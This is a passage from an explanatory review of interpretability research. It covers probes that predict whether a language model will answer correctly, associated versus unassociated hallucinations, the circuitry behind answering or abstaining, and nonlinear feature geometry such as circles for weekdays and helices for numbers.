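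Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to complete answers, because an early word might have committed the models to a specific answer. The larger models assigned higher probabilities to false specific answers than to true general ones, while the smaller models did the opposite. Specific answers became more probable relative to general ones when the prompt contained more background about the person.

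This is not surprising, because Pythia models are base models, trained only to predict text. In an encyclopedia, a place name usually follows "was born in", so such a model should predict one even if it has never seen the person's name. The result fits the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also guessed a sport when it ran without the chat format. Chat training can teach a model not to guess when a name is unfamiliar, but it did not do so in Bielik, PLLuM or Qwen3.

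## Do activations show whether the model will answer correctly?

A model can recognise a name but lack the fact needed to answer a question about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he did not write. Anticipating such errors requires a signal that predicts, before the model writes anything, whether its answer to a particular question will be correct.

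Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a trivia question correctly. They had the model answer each question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. To make the prediction, they added an output that turns the activation at the question's last token into a probability of knowing the answer, and trained it with the rest of the model.

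On new questions from the same trivia collection, TriviaQA, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, they reached 0.928 on simple arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The predictions also depended on information in the prompt. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted probability of a correct answer was 18%. It rose to 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

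Because the training changed the whole model, these results don't show that the original activations contained a direction for correct answers.

### Difference in means at the end of the question

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the difference in means to look for such a direction in unmodified models. They put questions from TriviaQA to six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token before the model answered, then checked the answer. The direction runs from the average activation before incorrect answers to the average before correct ones. A new question's score is its projection on this direction, measured from the midpoint of the two averages.

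The researchers used a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions to choose one layer per model. The early layers separated the two groups poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network.

They then applied the trivia direction to other kinds of questions without retraining it, and compared it with two baselines. The first was the model's own stated confidence, as a percentage. The second was a logistic regression classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range across the six models, and the last column compares the direction with the better baseline for each model.

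| Questions | Example | AUROC of the trivia direction | Difference from the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.73 to 0.83 | −0.06 to +0.07 |
| Cities | Country of Hungerford | 0.73 to 0.88 | +0.07 to +0.22 |
| Birth years | Thabo Mbeki | 0.68 to 0.83 | +0.06 to +0.12 |
| Olympic medals | Men's team gymnastics, 1948 | 0.59 to 0.77 | −0.04 to +0.11 |
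| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.78 to 0.86 | −0.08 to +0.35 |
| GSM8K | Clips sold in April and May | 0.50 to 0.60 | −0.10 to +0.02 |

The gains are clearest for cities and birth years, where the direction beat both baselines in every model. On trivia itself, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models, and a more flexible text classifier did better for all six. The wording of a trivia question therefore reveals a lot about whether a model will get it right, but the patterns a text classifier learns from trivia transfer poorly.

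Finding the direction takes little data. It worked well when learned from 160 trivia questions, and with 2,560 it matched the result from the full set of more than 48,000. However, ranking questions well did not guarantee a good cut-off. In Ministral 8B, the direction learned from trivia had an AUROC of 0.84 on city questions, but its accuracy on them was only 50% with a cut-off chosen on trivia. A direction and cut-off learned from city questions reached 77% accuracy.

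Using more trivia questions to learn the direction did not improve its accuracy on GSM8K. But when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned a direction from GSM8K itself, its accuracy was 65% to 67%, compared with about 50% for the trivia direction. The activations therefore contain some information about success in maths that the trivia direction does not capture.

Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pushed them to give a specific answer. The questions that led to this reply scored even lower than those the models got wrong, so the researchers suggest that the direction also represents confidence. But these scores are low partly because the researchers counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when they computed the direction, which pulled the average for incorrect answers towards such questions.

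The highest-scoring answers are also consistent with the score reflecting the model's confidence. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring errors was also about a famous person, A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882.

### Does the probe only recognise hard questions?

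A probe could predict whether a model will answer correctly by detecting how hard the question is for models in general, without detecting anything specific to that model. For example, most models can name the capital of France, but few can name the winner of an obscure Olympic event.

Comparing a model's results with people's can test part of this explanation. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used about 4,000 maths competition problems whose difficulty for humans could be measured from students' results. They had several models attempt the same problems repeatedly. Using activations from the end of the prompt, they trained one linear probe to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. The table shows the rank correlations for GPT-OSS-20B, whose users can choose how much it reasons before answering.

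| What the probe predicts | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Probes predicted how hard people find a problem more accurately than how often the model would solve it. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the model's predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every level of reasoning, the probe's prediction was a better guide to the model's success than human ratings were, so the probe detects more than human difficulty. Part of the decline in the table may come from the measurement, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated each success rate from only five attempts, and success rates vary little when a model solves nearly every problem.

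The study also supports the view that the trivia direction failed on GSM8K because it did not transfer to maths. Probes trained on maths problems predicted success on three maths tests, including GSM8K, with an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it answered.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a probe reads difficulty or something more specific. The researchers used their probes to send each problem to the model with the highest value of

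predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On one maths test, this matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest model while reducing costs by about 70%.

A signal that differs from human difficulty could still be the same in every language model, since models learn from similar text. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models differ by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's average predicted probability of success was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. In both cases, the model that answered correctly had predicted a higher chance of success on average, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points.

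Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, developed this into a systematic test. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations at the end of the question or another model's activations for the same question. The main comparison covered Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On the full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. Gemma's activations had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they also usually best predicted the other two models' success.

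The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so this result does not prove that the activations contain nothing specific to one model. Suppose models A and B agree on 80 of 100 questions. A probe that perfectly predicts B's success would be right about A on those 80 without containing any information specific to A, and wrong on the other 20. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on only the questions where one model was right and the other was wrong.

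On these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine pairings of model and factual dataset, but not in maths. The advantage appeared about a third of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which would fit a model looking up a stored fact. However, it was only 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers, in a version of the test that also used the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model. The reported gains imply that probes on a model's own activations reached an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, and stayed below 0.6 even at the best layer.

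The scores are low partly because the probes learned from all the questions. General difficulty is a useful clue across that full set, but it cannot show which of two models will succeed. Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter, since the probes kept a substantial part of their predictive power when the researchers reduced factual questions to their names and nouns.

Invented facts allow a cleaner comparison, because the questions can be equally hard and differ only in whether the model has seen the answer. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on some biographies of fictional people and withheld others. A small network then used the activation at the end of a question to classify the requested information as seen, unseen or a mixture. It was 67% to 69% accurate, while always choosing the most common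 class would be 40% accurate. But accuracy was below 50% on questions that asked the model to recall a fact instead of checking one. The study used a single training run of a very small model, so it is only preliminary evidence that activations show which facts a model has seen.

### Two answers to the same question

A model that samples its words at random can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The activation at the end of the question is the same both times, so a probe that reads only this activation makes the same prediction for both answers. To distinguish them, the probe has to read activations from after the model starts to reason.

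In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (November 2026), Kirin tested whether activations predict correct answers in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model answered each logic puzzle several times. Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within the first 48 tokens of reasoning. A linear probe on the activations for the prompt and those 48 tokens predicted whether the remaining answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words.

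The difficulty of the questions could explain much of this. On another 1,164 questions, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. Difficulty cannot explain that result, because it is the same for both answers.

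The evidence is still limited, with 73 pairs of answers from one model on one type of puzzle. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive. A separate language model, fine-tuned to read only the text of those 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe, so the text of the early reasoning may be enough to predict whether the answer will be correct.

Excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion was important because the probe could otherwise have been checking a finished answer. Earlier versions of the study read everything before the line marked "final answer", and an audit found that 56% of the answers had already given the correct conclusion before that line.

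### Recall is not the same as correctness

Milne's birth year illustrates a different problem. A model may recall a wrong answer that is strongly associated with a famous person. For example, it may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu", because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training text. For Brenda Johnston, a person the model has no information about, it may guess a plausible city, such as Portland.

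In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the Portland answer an unassociated one. They argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and that correct answers and associated hallucinations both involve recall.

To sort a model's errors, they used the following procedure:

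1. Run the prompt normally and record the probabilities of the next token.
2. Run it again, but block attention to the subject's name.
3. Measure how much the probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions.
4. Count an error as associated if the change is larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

Of 12,293 answers from LLaMA 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. The table shows how well different signals distinguished correct answers from each type of error, measured by AUROC.

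| Signal | Associated errors, LLaMA | Unassociated errors, LLaMA | Associated errors, Mistral | Unassociated errors, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

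In LLaMA, every signal detected unassociated errors well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.69. The answer's probability and the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, were no better than guessing at detecting these errors, and the three signals from inside the model were somewhat better.

An overall score can hide a probe's weakness on associated errors. Because only 16% of LLaMA's errors were associated, a single probe that scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones would still have an AUROC of 0.89 on all errors together. Yet associated errors are concentrated in the subjects people are most likely to ask about, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular.

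The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

The result is partly circular, because the procedure counts an error as associated if it depends on attention to the subject's name about as strongly as a correct answer does. The researchers acknowledge this for attention, but respond that disrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors similarly. An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly above chance, so the activations may contain a little information about correctness beyond recall.

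Recall would explain several of the earlier results. A direction learned from trivia worked for questions about cities and birth years, which also depend on stored facts, but not for word problems that require several steps of calculation. It did work for simple sums, but a model may recall the answer to 5 plus 2 instead of calculating it. Recall also fits the finding that a model's own activations had an advantage for facts but not for maths, because models differ in which facts they have stored.

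### Why a model answers anyway

A model may also answer even when its activations contain a sign that it doesn't know the answer. In Brzezinka's study of Polish names, three of the four largest models never declined a question, even though their activations separated real names from invented ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examined how this happens inside the network.

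They measured the model's tendency to answer just before it writes its first token:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

Tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" count as abstentions, and all other tokens count as answers. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin is essentially the final activation measured along the difference between the unembedding vectors of two tokens, although these tokens, and therefore the direction, can change between questions.

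The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary information. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (range 0.640 to 0.913). Since the model computes the margin from its final activation, that activation must contain information about whether the question has an answer. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The margin was usually lower for these questions than for answerable ones, but not low enough to make the model abstain.

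Because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the margin into contributions from each attention head and feedforward layer. If four successive layers contribute +2, +3, +1 and −4, the margin is +2 and the model answers, even though the last layer shifted the margin strongly towards abstaining. If that layer had contributed −7, the margin would have been −1 and the model would have abstained.

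Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On unanswerable questions, the running total rose until about 80% of the way through the network. It then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% and dropped too late.

To find the responsible components, they gave every head and feedforward layer an adjustable gate that could reduce its output to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. One training run also pushed all the gates towards open, and another pushed them towards closed. Components whose gates stayed open despite the push to close promote answering, while those whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open promote abstaining. The two groups together made up 5.2% of all components in the median model, and those that promote answering tended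 to come earlier.

Moderately amplifying the abstaining group made the models answer fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but abstain on more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Amplifying the answering group to an extreme degree almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. But the models still answered many unanswerable questions, however strongly the researchers amplified the abstaining group.

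Removing the components that promote answering mostly made models abstain less often, the opposite of what their name suggests. It turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components therefore not only push models to answer but also help them tell which questions are answerable.

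The model's final decision does not fully use this information. A small neural network given the separate contributions of these components was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on the sign of the margin, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Logistic regression on the same contributions gave a 10.6-point improvement, so weighting them differently from the model is enough to get most of the gain.

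Training may be one reason models lean towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues point out that common training and testing methods reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

The study covers only unanswerable questions and does not test wrong answers to answerable ones. A late correction might be too weak to stop a model from inventing a birthplace for Brenda Johnston, but in the Obama and Chicago case, the activations may contain hardly any sign of an error.

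## Which concepts are not single directions?

Gender, sentiment and familiarity with a name each gave researchers a usable direction, while truth needed two axes in some layers. Other concepts, such as the days of the week, fit a single direction even less well. What such cases mean for the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of it. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two:

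- Strong: neural networks represent all the features they use as directions.
- Weak: neural networks represent some features as directions.

A single counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version requires only that at least one feature be a direction, so no counterexample can refute it, and the evidence on sentiment is arguably enough to establish it. But the weak version predicts little. As Lee and colleagues point out, evidence for one feature doesn't carry over to another feature or another model.

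Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false, and later commented that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Some research plans implicitly rely on the strong version, such as the proposal to check that a model is safe by listing all its features and examining each one. Such a list could miss abilities that have no feature of their own. For example, a chess program might move its knights correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, without any direction that represents the rule for how knights move.

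Learning more directions is not always better either. Three colours and three shapes need only six directions, but a large sparse autoencoder might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. These arguments are theoretical, but the following counterexamples come from trained networks.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. A feature that combines a place's latitude and longitude, for example, does not qualify, because one can treat the two as separate features.

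Engels et al. (2024) grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looked at the part of each activation that a single group accounts for. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the 20th century. Of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

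Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle zero. Each day is then 51.4 degrees further round than the one before:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

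Wednesday and Saturday have the same value, −0.22, when projected onto the first axis. Tilting the axis slightly would separate them, but no single axis can keep every day next to both its neighbours, because the week is a cycle and the days at either end of a line have only one day beside them.

Steering with a fixed vector also fails. The step from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97). Adding it to Saturday should give Monday, but it gives about (−1.4, 0), which is in the opposite direction. Moving any day forward by two requires rotating it by 103 degrees.

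To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly.

The researchers then edited the activation at the name of the day. They reduced the activations to their five main components and trained a linear probe to predict a day's two coordinates on the circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane of the circle to its average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the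 answer depended on the point's angle.

A probe with five weights per coordinate can force many arrangements of only seven days into a rough circle, so two other results are important. The days also formed a circle along the two main components of the activations, which are computed without labels. And the edit worked nearly as well in the plane from the sparse autoencoder, where its average effect on the scores at layer 8 was 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the trained probe.

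The search turned up few other clear cases. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or whether their method misses them. Lee and colleagues list a 2025 study by Modell and colleagues as further evidence for the circles of days and months.

### Is a circle still linear?

A circle lies in a plane, which is a two-dimensional linear subspace. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition of a linear representation had mixed up two claims. One is that each feature has a single dimension. The other, which Olah considers more important, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense:

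- Addition: if several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
- Scaling: a more intense feature has a longer vector that points the same way.

A circle can meet both conditions. In GPT-2, the main component of the activations for days was a measure of intensity, which set the radius of the circle, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the full shape is closer to a cone. Each day still has its own direction, so linear probes for one chosen value keep working. In the table, the dot product with Wednesday's vector is 1 for Wednesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a probe with a cut-off of 0.8 separates Wednesday perfectly from the other days.

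Engels and colleagues call their features linear because each lies in a small linear subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

The reply still concedes that a feature cannot always be described by one direction and one number. Every point on the circle has a direction, including the points between two days, so the directions no longer form a fixed list that can be counted. Olah suggested that it would be natural to speak of one multidimensional feature if midnight on Tuesday fell between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral, where "very late on Tuesday" lies towards Wednesday and "very early on Tuesday" towards Monday.

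The condition of lying in a linear subspace is also easy to meet, because any seven points fit into a subspace of at most seven dimensions. The claim is therefore informative only if the subspace is small and the features in it add and scale as Olah describes. Olah writes that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if the features did not add and scale this way.

### Numbers on a helix

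Numbers combine a line with several circles, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the activation for a number a with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A matrix then maps these nine quantities into the residual stream. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, and here four circles share one line. Some properties of a number still have a single direction. The line represents the number's size, and a single direction is enough to separate even from odd because the circle with period 2 has only two positions. The last digit needs the circle with period 10, which spans two dimensions.

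On these circles, one can add numbers by adding their angles, as on a clock. For example, to add 25 to 37 on the circle with period 10, where each unit is 36 degrees, one starts at 252 degrees (the position for 7) and turns 180 degrees to reach 72 degrees, the position for 2. On the circle with period 100, where each unit is 3.6 degrees, 37 is at 133.2 degrees, and adding 25 turns this by 90 degrees to 223.2 degrees, the position for 62.

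Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix formula's prediction for *a*, and measured the increase in the score of the correct answer for *a*. The table compares the helix with patching in the real activation, its first nine principal components, or a polynomial with nine terms.

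| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix captured most of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. For the other three tasks, the principal components did better, which suggests that the activations contain structure the helix leaves out. The researchers also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

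They propose that GPT-J's attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, where feedforward layers combine them into a helix for the sum. This step has to be nonlinear, because adding angles requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in individual neurons. The table doesn't show which of the two accounts is right, since it covers how the model stores a number, not how it adds. Olah's reply also applies to the helix, which lies in a nine-dimensional linear subspace.

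### Storing tokens by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code in small recurrent networks that the reply does not cover. The networks read up to nine random tokens, compressed them into one vector and had to repeat them in order. The researchers expected a separate subspace for each position, but the smallest networks seemed to use the same directions for every position, with a different magnitude for each.

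Decimal digits work similarly. The number 0.372 stores 3, 7 and 2 on a single line, each at a tenth of the scale of the one before. No projection gives the second digit alone. To read the 7, one has to identify the 3, subtract 0.3 and look at what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of encoding an onion representation because one has to peel off the layers in turn.

They tested three possible codes by trying to change stored tokens. The table shows how often the network then repeated the edited sequence correctly.

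| Code | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks did the original task with at least 95% accuracy. The linear edits failed in the two smallest networks, possibly because the search, a variant of DAS, missed the right subspaces. However, the same search succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output as input.

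This is good evidence against the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because these networks were not transformers and learned only one artificial task. The larger networks stored each position in its own linear subspace.

### Black or white, mine or yours

A concept can also look nonlinear because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. In Othello-GPT, a small GPT model trained on Othello games, linear probes classified pieces almost perfectly as "mine or yours" but poorly as "black or white".

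Some arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Let x be 1 if a stone belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The stone is black whenever x × t = 1:

| | Black's turn (t = 1) | White's turn (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (x = 1) | black | white |
| Yours (x = −1) | white | black |

If x and t are the two coordinates of an activation, the black stones are at two opposite corners of a square and the white stones are at the other two. A linear probe divides the square with a straight line, which can put at most three of the four corners on the correct side. A direction can therefore represent x perfectly, and another can represent t perfectly, even though no single direction represents colour.

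Relabeling the circle of days in the same way, as two linear features for its two axes, would give features that are not independent. If the value on the first axis is −0.22, the value on the second must be 0.97 or −0.97. Any other pair of axes in the plane would also work equally well, whereas x and t each have their own meaning.

### Categories and hierarchies

Animals can be mammals, birds or fish, so a single direction from one word to another cannot represent the whole category. In their work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues assign a vector to each alternative and represent the category as the shape with these vectors as its corners, such as a triangle for three alternatives. Their evidence that the levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular is weak, because nonsense categories gave the same pattern.

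In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) defines a category by its attributes instead. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and the category is the region where the projections exceed all the thresholds. Suppose a bird must score above 1 for having feathers and above 1 for laying eggs. A word at (2, 2) is a bird, but words at (4, 0) and (0, 4) are not. No single direction can separate the bird from both others, because (2, 2) lies halfway between them and its projection onto any direction is the average of theirs.

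In this account, the attributes are linear, but the category is a region rather than a single direction. A narrower category, such as eagles, has additional attributes and so occupies a smaller region inside the broader one. Xiong reports support for this account in several domains, but GPT-4o assigned the attributes to the words, so the results depend partly on its labelling.

The most direct evidence on hierarchies in the middle layers comes from Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For each level of a hierarchy, such as cities and their countries, they estimated a linear map from the activation for the lower item to the activation for the higher one. Running the map backwards gave a direction for each higher item, such as "part of Japan". They built the maps from some branches of a hierarchy and tested them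 on others, for example building them from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on places in Asia and Africa.

They then tried to change the model's answers. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. The edit counted as a success if Germany became more probable than France. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

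| Hierarchy | Correct higher item identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

A linear classifier (a support vector machine) did worse on every measure, although its training data included some of the test examples. The method sometimes got a narrow category wrong but a broader one right, and sometimes the reverse. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but still in Asia, and it classified dolphins correctly as cetaceans but also as fish.

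Hierarchies seem to need many directions. Sakata and colleagues got the highest scores when they limited the maps to about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the 3,000 to 5,000 in these models. Maps from one hierarchy could often still identify the right items in another, but edits based on them mostly failed. So the hierarchies share some information that can be read from the model, but the directions that change its answers differ between hierarchies, such as those for places and people.

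The study covers only relations that the models got right in a multiple-choice test. Edits were also much less effective in Qwen3 14B, where only 12% of edits for organisms succeeded on examples shared by all four models.

### Steering along a curve

If activations for a concept lie on a curve, moving them in a straight line can take them out of the region where they normally occur. On the circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), while the midpoint along the circle is (0.22, 0.97). Both point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but the first has a length of only 0.22, compared with 1 for the second, so moving in a straight line nearly erases the information about the day.

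In 2026, Sarfati and colleagues compared the two routes in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model a long series of random whole numbers, and its predictions for the next number gradually came to match the average and spread of the series. When the researchers varied the average and kept the spread fixed, the activations at layer 15 formed a curve.

Steering straight from one average to another changed the predicted average but also made the predictions more spread out. Steering along the curve was more precise in this test because it changed the average while keeping the spread nearly constant over a certain range. The task is artificial and the model is small, so it is unclear whether the advantage extends to more abstract concepts.

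Sarfati and colleagues also tried to describe every combination of average and spread as the sum of a point on one curve and a point on another. This worked near the starting point but became less accurate further away. If the average and the spread are separate features, they do not simply add up, which is the kind of failure Olah considered serious. One could instead treat them as a single two-dimensional feature.

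### How many features can a layer hold?

Even when every feature has its own direction, linear probes may be unable to read them all. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore separate two properties:

- Linear representation: the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.
- Linear accessibility: for each feature, there is a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's strength, up to a small error ε.

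A linear probe can't always recover the parts of a sum. For example, 0.372 is 0.1 × 3 + 0.01 × 7 + 0.001 × 2, but no linear probe can recover the 7 from it. Similarly, in the onion code, one can replace a token by adding a vector but can't read the token with a projection.

Suppose there are m possible features, at most k of which are active in any one text. The table gives the number of dimensions the activation needs, up to constant factors. For linear probes, these factors depend on ε.

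| How one reads the features | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | (k² / log k) × log(m/k) | k² × log m |
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | – | k × log(m/k) |

The bottom row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals that are mostly zero from few measurements. Garg and colleagues proved the two nearly matching bounds for linear probes. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with the square of k with linear reading, but is only about k times a logarithm with nonlinear methods. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

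The proof that k² × log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If the dot product of any two directions is below ε/k in size, then k active features together change a reading by less than ε. About 4 × (k/ε)² × ln m dimensions are enough to guarantee this. For a million features, with at most four active at once and an error below 0.5, about 3,500 dimensions are enough, fewer than the 4,096 that many models have. With eight active features, the bound gives about 14,000. Squaring the number of features, from a million to a trillion, doubles this bound.

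These figures guarantee a correct reading even in the worst case, when all the interference points the same way. In practice, much of it may cancel out. The bounds also describe only what is possible, not what trained models do.

The theory requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other features, but the feature vectors don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, if "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both perfectly, although the two features are only 45 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues show that feature vectors can even be almost parallel if they or the probes are long enough. If all the vectors have a length close to 1, each probe has to point in nearly the same direction as its feature, so the feature vectors have to be nearly perpendicular too.
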